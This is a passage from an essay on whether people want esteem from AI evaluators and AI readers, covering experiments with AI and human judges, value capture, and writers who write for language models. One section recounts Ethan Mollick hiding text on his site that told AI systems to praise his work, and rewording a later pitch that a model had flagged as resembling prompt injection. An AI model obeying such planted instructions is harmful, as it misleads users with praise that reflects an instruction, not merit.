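The shorter time is also weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because pasting a caption takes about a third as long as typing one, and the time difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for pasting. By a rough calculation, 26 people who pasted in nearly every round produced about three-quarters of all the pasted captions, so the difference in pasting depends heavily on how those few people happened to be divided between the groups. Pasting is only a proxy for using outside tools, but 13 of the 26 predicted that detection software would flag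 at least one of their captions as AI-written, when the researchers offered $1 for a correct prediction.

If the AI judge did make people keener to use AI, this may be because they expected a human judge to disapprove. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers with human evaluators to impress relied less on AI recommendations, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. Their worry was justified, because when workers judged one another, accepting three more AI recommendations hurt someone's evaluation slightly more than getting an answer wrong. These workers gave up accuracy to protect their image, and perhaps their income too, since future employers would see the feedback on their profiles.

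### Why the bonus depended on rank

People might take less care when ChatGPT is the judge because they expect it to be lenient. If every caption that scored 7 or more had won a bonus, a writer who expected a lenient judge could have put in less effort and still hoped to win one. Almog and colleagues avoided this problem by basing the bonus on how each caption ranked against others scored by the same judge.

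Suppose a caption's score is *s* = *q* + *b* + *ε*, where *q* is its merit in the judge's eyes, *b* is the judge's leniency and *ε* is chance error. The difference between two captions is

*s*₁ − *s*₂ = (*q*₁ − *q*₂) + (*ε*₁ − *ε*₂)

The leniency *b* drops out because adding two points to every caption doesn't change their order. Three in ten people will earn the bonus however generous the judge is, so someone who expects leniency has no reason to try less hard.

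Other beliefs could still matter. Someone who thinks ChatGPT's scores are erratic would expect careful work to improve their rank less. Someone who thinks it gives nearly everyone full marks may expect chance to decide which of the tied captions wins the bonus. Both judges favored longer captions, the graduate students more strongly, but the writers may have believed that ChatGPT favored length and a graduate student favored concision. The experiment is now two years old, and people who have since had ChatGPT mark a lot of their work may have different ideas about what it rewards.

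Almog and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a good mark from a person is worth more in itself. They asked writers how happy a high score from their assigned judge made them feel, apart from the money. The average was 4.41 out of 5 for the human judge and 4.09 for ChatGPT, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations if nearly everyone answered. None of the other studies of work and hiring came as close to measuring esteem. The graduate students can't have finished grading when the writers answered, so the writers were probably imagining the score. They still expected to enjoy a high score from ChatGPT a good deal.

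### Comments from a teacher

In a classroom, the reward is often less immediate, and teachers hope students will want to do the work for its own sake. *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating* (Liu and Shi, 2026) compared AI and human feedback on the writing of 287 first-year students at one university. The students had 45 minutes to argue for or against a compulsory course in artificial intelligence. A week later, they received comments from a language model, comments from an experienced writing instructor, or only a prompt to review their essay, and then had 40 minutes to revise it. The two sets of comments followed the same marking criteria and were about equally long, and the students knew whether theirs came from the AI or the instructor.

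Raters who didn't know which group an essay came from gave the revised essays average scores of 54.7 out of 100 after AI feedback, 54.6 after teacher feedback and 48.3 after neither, adjusted for the quality of the first drafts. The two kinds of feedback helped about equally, and the trial was large enough to make a true difference of more than about three points unlikely. Scores still fell from first draft to revision in all three groups, by 7 points with either kind of feedback and by 13 without it. Liu and Shi think the students were tired and short of time when they revised, and the students' course credit didn't depend on the quality of the revision.

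The students' motivation did depend on who had written the comments. On questions such as whether they would enjoy doing a similar task again, they averaged 5.16 out of 7 with teacher feedback, 4.90 with AI feedback and 4.61 with no feedback. The gap between teacher and AI was modest (*d* = 0.31), and AI feedback was clearly better than none.

Students found the two sets of comments equally useful, but they felt more connected to the teacher (4.65 against 4.12). They were asked, for example, whether the feedback "made me feel that someone cared about my writing". This feeling of connection statistically accounted for nearly all of the gap in motivation. It may not have caused the gap, since students answered the questions about connection and motivation at the same time, and those who enjoyed the task may have felt warmer towards whoever had commented on it.

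The human and AI comments differed here in wording as well as label, unlike in most of the experiments on supportive messages. One instructor wrote all the human comments, and nobody independently rated their tone, so the instructor may have been more encouraging than the language model. Swapping the labels for some students would separate the effect of the label from that of the wording.

Someone can also care about a student's writing without admiring it. The result therefore fits Li's suggestion, that people want to matter to someone, at least as well as the view that they want a human's good opinion.

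### Telling compliance from a wish for esteem

Adapting to a judge doesn't prove that someone is merely being strategic, because people who want esteem adapt too. Ruth reads her funniest story to a group that likes comedy and her saddest to a group that doesn't, and she wants both groups to admire her. Participants in Goergen and colleagues' study also shaped their answers for a human judge.

A researcher would therefore have to separate the judge's opinion from whatever depends on it. Three changes to the experiments above would help.

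| Change | If people want only the reward | If they also want the judge's esteem |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery awards the bonus, but the AI still gives its verdict | They stop adapting and take less care | They still try to impress the AI |
| The AI's verdict becomes available after the bonus is settled | They don't bother to look, unless it would help them next time | They want to see it, and might pay a little to do so |
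| The AI praised them only because it had mixed up two files, but they keep the bonus | They don't mind | They are disappointed |

Each test needs a human judge for comparison, since some people may not care much about a graduate student's opinion of their captions either. The second test also needs a verdict that contains no advice, because people may want the verdict to learn how to improve.

The existing evidence gives only hints. Almog and colleagues paid the same bonus for approval from the human or the AI judge, so if people took more care over each sentence for the human, the size of the bonus wasn't the reason. They may have wanted the human's esteem, or believed that careful writing was more likely to impress a human. In Goergen's representative sample, the AI label seemed to matter more to people who were afraid of others thinking badly of them, which would be odd if they cared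 only about the job. But this pattern was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.066).

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* mentions two studies in which people thought better of an organisation if a human manager reviewed their application after an AI had rejected it. They may have wanted a second chance at the job, but they may also have wanted a person to read about them before saying no. Some of Rubin's participants were similarly willing to wait for a human reader who would never reply.

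### When the score becomes the goal

A person can start by complying with a measure and end up caring about it. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher Nguyen (2024) describes a couple on a European holiday who refused to go to the opera with a friend because it wouldn't add enough steps to their Fitbits. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but that the number was clearer than anything else they cared about.

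He calls this value capture. It happens when people whose values are rich and subtle, or still forming, encounter a simpler version of those values in their surroundings, often a number, and let it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own lives. They may do this willingly, as when someone buys a Fitbit for motivation.

Nguyen's main example also shows how capture differs from compliance. It comes from a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of the *US News* rankings of American law schools. Schools with an unusual mission, such as serving poor local communities, fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants. Most of them gave up the mission, but their administrators may have kept their values and had no choice. Many of the students changed more deeply. Before the rankings, choosing a school had often made students think about what kind of lawyer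 they wanted to be. Afterwards, most seemed to want the "best" school and relied on the ranking to identify it.

Some students were being practical, since employers look at rankings too. But scores can attract people even without any reward. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's finding that governments became very keen to climb a United Nations index ranking countries by quality of life, although nothing concrete depended on their position. He thinks numbers attract us partly because they relieve us of uncertainty about what we want and whether we have achieved it. They are also easy to explain to other people. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says he went into philosophy to think about the meaning of life, became obsessed with publishing in highly ranked journals, and found himself writing philosophy that bored him.

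Suppose Ruth takes a job writing captions for a picture library, where an AI scores each one out of 9. She notices that long captions score well, so she complies by writing long ones, but complains about it to her friend. A year later, she would still say she cares about good prose, but when she looks back over a week's work, she thinks of the 8s as good and the 6s as poor without rereading them. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the score now determines how she applies her values, though she still describes them the same way.

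Ruth might still not want the AI's esteem, just as the couple with the Fitbits presumably didn't want esteem from a wristband. An AI evaluator could therefore change what people want without becoming an audience for them. A researcher who saw Ruth trying to get 8s could easily mistake the AI for a new reference group.

One objection is that people often keep a measure separate from their own values. Students cram for an exam they think is silly and forget the material the next day. Applicants call themselves "results-driven" and laugh about it afterwards. Nguyen accepts that this is possible, and he does not count it as capture when someone uses a measure as a tool and regularly checks whether it still serves what they want. But he argues that the clarity of a score makes it hard to keep institutional metrics at "emotional arm's length". He has heard from many people who started wearing a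 Fitbit for their health and years later had forgotten about everything except the steps.

The experiments on applicants support the objection so far. In the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), de Bellis warns, "We become what we believe AI wants to see: analytical, rule-compliant, predictable." But in his own study, people who described themselves to an AI and then, days later, to a human presented themselves as less analytical the second time. They had changed what they said to get a place, and there is no sign that their personalities had changed.

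The applicants had also never received a score. Value capture needs an explicit measure that someone lives with, and they were guessing at a standard nobody had shown them. An applicant may deal with an AI evaluator for half an hour, while someone in Ruth's imagined job would see its scores every day, so the objection is much more convincing for the applicant. A fair test would follow two groups of caption writers for a year, one with daily AI scores and the other with occasional written comments from an editor. The researchers would then hide the scores and ask each writer to pick their ten best captions and explain why.

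## Writers who count AI systems among their readers

Some writers have chosen AI as an audience, unlike job applicants, who face an AI judge because an employer chose it. The economist Tyler Cowen argued for writing for AI in a January 2025 newspaper column, *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*. Developers train language models on text from the web, so anyone who posts there is already writing for AI, and Cowen thinks people should do it deliberately.

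Cowen writes for AI systems partly to teach them things they don't know, or to change their view of a topic. He uses language models at least ten times as much as Google and expects many others to do the same, so a writer who shifts a model's answers even slightly could influence a lot of people. He also gives a "less secular" reason. People eventually forget almost all writers, even famous ones, but a model trained on their work could give their great-grandchildren a good idea of what they thought. He advises writers who want this to cover many subjects, and to say what upsets them and what they treasure.

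Cowen has taken his own advice. A New Yorker passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025) reports that he began blogging about unremarkable periods of his life, such as ages four to seven. The posts might not interest his human readers, but they could help a future AI write a good biography of him.

### Influence, survival and esteem

A writer can want influence, survival and esteem all at once, but only esteem depends on what the AI thinks of the writer.

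| What the writer wants | What would count as success | Must the AI judge the writer favourably? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | People get the writer's ideas from an AI's answers | No, it can repeat an idea without crediting anyone |
| Survival | An AI preserves the writer's views and manner, or recreates the writer | No, it can preserve a bore just as well |
| Esteem | An AI thinks well of the writer or the work | Yes |

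Long before computers existed, people wanted to be remembered even if they weren't admired. Herostratus, whose name is still known, is said to have burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus so that he would be remembered.

Cowen's column is mostly about influence and survival. He suggests convincing AI systems that you are important because they might then pass on more of your ideas. He came closer to wanting their regard in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he said he had written his last book, on the greatest economists, mostly for the AIs: "I wanted them to know I appreciate them." He was writing the next one even more for them, and hoped it would shape "how they see me". He said it no longer mattered whether the *TLS*, a literary review, picked it up.

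That could be displacement, with an AI replacing a reviewer as the judge whose opinion matters. But reviews bring publicity as well as a verdict, and Cowen may have meant only that he no longer needed the publicity. He also mentioned that AI systems will have money to spend, which is a practical reason to be on good terms with them.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, has influenced much of this discussion. In a comment reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (2024), he said he would pay to have his website included in training data. He also publishes his code with detailed explanations so that future models will be more useful to him. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, he describes writing as a vote on what AI becomes, and warns that a value nobody writes down doesn't exist as far as the AI is concerned. He adds that writing creates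 "a sort of immortality".

Branwen also thinks people should consider how future models will treat them. His example is Kevin Roose, a journalist who had a notorious conversation with Microsoft's Sydney chatbot. Branwen says that models now mistreat Roose because of what they have learned about it. By the same logic, people can write as the person they would like to become, and so mould themselves "in the eyes of AI". This is a concern with reputation, but someone can want a good reputation for the treatment it brings, and Branwen doesn't say that he wants models to admire him.

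Kevin Kelly, who writes the blog The Technium, is more open about enjoying the recognition. In *Paying AIs to Read My Books*, he describes finding four of his books in a list of pirated works that the AI company Anthropic had downloaded. He felt "honored" to be in a group of books that could train AI, and "flattered" that his ideas might reach millions of people. But being on the list was little evidence of merit, because the pirates hoped to make every book available. Anthropic also says it did not train its released models on that library.

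Kelly also predicts that authors will boast about how deeply AI systems have absorbed their work. They would presumably boast to other people, so an AI's attention would be a way to win human esteem. In *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* (*The American Scholar*, October 2025), Dan Kagan-Kans makes a similar point about writers who want status. People already respect writers whom other people recommend, and he expects them to respect writers whom AI recommends too.

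### Whether flattery works on a machine

Cowen advises writers to be nice to AI systems and recognise their importance. Scholars tend to cite those who cite them, and models trained on human writing may do the same, though he admits this is conjecture. Kagan-Kans jokes that if models favour people who praise them, writers might want to be "a little sycophantic", and he imagines every article opening with a plea to "most wise GPT".

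The software engineer Sean Goedecke doubts that writers can gain influence over AI systems by being nice to them. In *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, he compares this to being nice to Google in the hope of a higher search ranking. A model doesn't consciously decide which authors to learn from during training. Goedecke says a text's influence depends on how well represented it is in the training data and how well it fits the personality the developer gives the model.

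He adds that training data contains far more discussion of a popular blog post than text from the post itself. For example, Tanya Reilly popularised the term "glue work" for the under-rewarded coordination that holds a team together. When someone asks GPT-5 about coordination work, it uses her term straight away. So a writer who wants to influence a model would do better to interest other people than to compliment the model.

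Goedecke's argument is convincing for training, but chatbots also read web pages while answering questions, and the wording of a page can then directly affect the reply. According to One Useful Thing's *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick hid text on his website telling AI systems to say that they greatly respected his work. For a while they often did, but the trick no longer works. Because they were following his instruction, their praise was not evidence of the quality of his work.

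In 2026, Mollick had a new book to sell and asked, "So how do I get an AI to like what I do?" He wrote a web page addressed to AI agents and had software test versions of it on dozens of models. GPT-5.5 flagged "buy your human this book" as resembling a prompt injection, which is text meant to give orders to any AI that reads it. On the finished page, Co-Existence's *For AI Agents*, he instead asks the AI to "consider buying" the book and argues that a better-informed user would make the AI more effective.

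Mollick wanted the AI to like the book so that it would recommend the book to people. He resembles the applicants who emphasised their analytical side for an AI assessor, except that he could test his pitch on the AI as often as he liked.

### What writers have changed for AI readers

Mollick's previous book contained 128 em-dashes. Many people now take them as a sign of AI writing, so he used far fewer in his new book to show that a human had written it. He lifted this restriction for the page aimed at AI, because he thinks AI likes AI writing.

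Andrew Maynard went further and turned his 2018 book about science-fiction films into a website meant mainly for AI, as he describes in The Future of Being Human's *Spoiler Alert*. The site has more than 140 text files, and the original book makes up less than a tenth of them. He added the story behind the book, films he had considered but left out, and guides to its themes. But the intended reader is still a person, who asks a chatbot questions and gets answers drawn from the site. Maynard wanted to give the book new life, and doesn't mention wanting an AI to admire it.

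Other writers have changed less. Charlie Guo says in *The Bots Are Reading Along* (Artificial Ignorance, 2026) that he thinks a little more about structure and clarity now that he knows Claude cites his posts. But he writes mainly to work out what he thinks, so he treats any audience as a bonus. Goedecke recommends publishing more and avoiding paywalls, but sees no reason to write differently.

Branwen's *Writing for LLMs So They Listen* gives the most detailed advice on content. He recommends recording what nobody else has recorded, such as odd incidents, unusual preferences and failed attempts. His ideal text is a farmer's account, in an African language that hardly appears online, of building a fence while the village gossips watch. He warns against trying to manipulate models, because they are good at detecting fakes.

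Branwen suspects that models treat whatever a novelist says as true only within the story. A model trained on the Harry Potter novels, for example, learns that wizards travel by fireplace in the stories, but it never suggests this as a way for real people to travel. If he is right, Ruth's stories would influence an AI's view of the world less than an essay would, though the AI might still be able to judge them as stories.

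### Alexander's three objections

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Kagan-Kans's article in November 2025 with *Writing For The AIs*. He distinguishes three aims of such writing (passing on knowledge, persuading AI systems, and helping them model the writer well enough to recreate him) and finds a problem with each.

He has the least trouble with passing on knowledge. When he asks GPT a question, it sometimes refers him to one of his own posts, and if it does the same for the next thousand people who ask, he will be pleased with his work. But he expects this to last only a few years, until AI can review the evidence as well as he can. A commenter on his post objected that good explainers also rely on experience they have never written down. Branwen wants people to publish this kind of material.

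Persuading AIs seems harder. Suppose Alexander writes a good argument for atheism. He expects companies to train their models to be neutral about religion, whatever else is in the training data. If they didn't, an AI might average everything it had read, and his essay would have little effect against thousands of years of religious writing. Or the AI might reason through the question itself, and a superintelligence would get far beyond anything he could add. The essay matters only if the AI is discerning enough to value it above millions of careless comments but can still learn something from it. Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would produce that result.

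Guo replies that a writer on a narrow enough subject has few competitors. This is a good answer for knowledge but a weaker one for values, because an AI can learn facts about fence posts from a farmer without adopting the farmer's religion. Kagan-Kans compares writing for AI to voting, which people do without expecting to decide the election. The comparison somewhat overstates the writer's influence, because developers can discard any text they like, whereas election officials have to count every vote.

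Alexander has no practical objection to being recreated, but the idea gives him "the creeps". He hates AI imitations of his style because they reproduce the quirks he most dislikes. He doubts that a better copy would be him, since different people can share a style and opinions. He also quotes Alexander Pope's line that superior beings "would show a Newton as we show an ape", and says he doesn't want to be kept in a zoo to show what bloggers were like, a role that would bring him plenty of attention but little esteem.

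He is tempted only by the hope that a model of him might move an AI towards his values. But an AI that consulted simulated people about their values would already need some basic values of its own, such as fairness. Beyond those, he doesn't think he should impose his preferences on his descendants, even if they write bad poetry. Someone assembling great books to train an AI once asked him to recommend additions, and he couldn't settle on one. He wondered what it would be like to write a book he could recommend without reservation, which is closer to Smith's wish to deserve praise than to a wish to receive it.

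None of Alexander's three aims is to win an AI's approval. Goedecke, who discusses the same list, says only the first motivates him, because he wants AI to share his ideas with other people.

### Readers one will never meet

Henry Oliver, in The Common Reader, connects writing for AI with poets' old ambition to win immortal fame. Horace claimed to have built a monument more lasting than bronze, and people still read him two thousand years later. Oliver thinks writing for the future now largely means writing for an AI audience.

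People who hope for posthumous fame want the good opinion of readers they will never meet. Smith observed that some have even given up their lives for fame they could not enjoy, because they enjoyed imagining it beforehand. So an audience can matter to someone before it exists. Kagan-Kans, who admits he isn't entirely serious, imagines vast future intelligences debating what each shade of tone in his writing reveals about him, and finds the thought flattering.

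People in many different societies chose to copy, translate and teach Horace's poems when they could have spent the time on something else. Luck also affects which works survive, but so many separate choices are good evidence that the poems are worth reading. An AI trained on everything available involves no such selection. A program that collects web pages for training may take Ruth's best story and her worst on the same afternoon, so if traces of both survive in a model a century from now, that will be little evidence of the quality of either.

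A human reader can also be moved. In an 1859 letter quoted in American University's *Insights and Impact*, George Eliot said she wanted her readers to feel "the pains and joys of those who differ from themselves". An AI might explain those pains well, but nobody has shown that it can feel them. Kagan-Kans thinks AI readers may be no use to authors who write to provoke emotion, at least until machines have feelings. An AI could still help an author like Eliot by recommending her novel to someone who would be moved by it.

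AI gives writers more attention than almost any human reader would. Kelly points out that it will read every page, including the footnotes and bibliography, and then all the author's other books. Branwen says that a writer cannot exhaust its patience. But it would read a dull book just as thoroughly, so its attention is not a sign of approval. Its understanding may be worth more. Kagan-Kans found Claude "disquietingly decent" at grasping his work. Unlike posterity, it could give him comments while he was alive, though he had to prompt it repeatedly to get the best ones.

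Kagan-Kans hopes that AI might one day search every library for forgotten great writers. Human readers can't read everything, so this would be an advantage, but the AI would need good taste. A reader commenting on Oliver's post complained that AI feedback pushed their essays towards bullet points and business prose. Whenever they asked for an example of an unconventional chapter, they got the same famous one, which Jennifer Egan wrote as PowerPoint slides. Newer models may do better, but an AI with these habits would probably overlook the writers Kagan-Kans has in mind.

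Even a writer who addresses an AI may have people in mind. Kagan-Kans notes that Augustine addressed his *Confessions* to God, yet the book reads as if he meant it for people reading about a man who writes to God. Cowen ended his newspaper column by asking any AI reading it what it thought, a question his human readers would also see. Kagan-Kans isn't sure whom he himself writes for. Since he started thinking about AI readers, he has worked with more urgency and sometimes chosen more lasting themes, but he suspects this may be because he has also had a baby.
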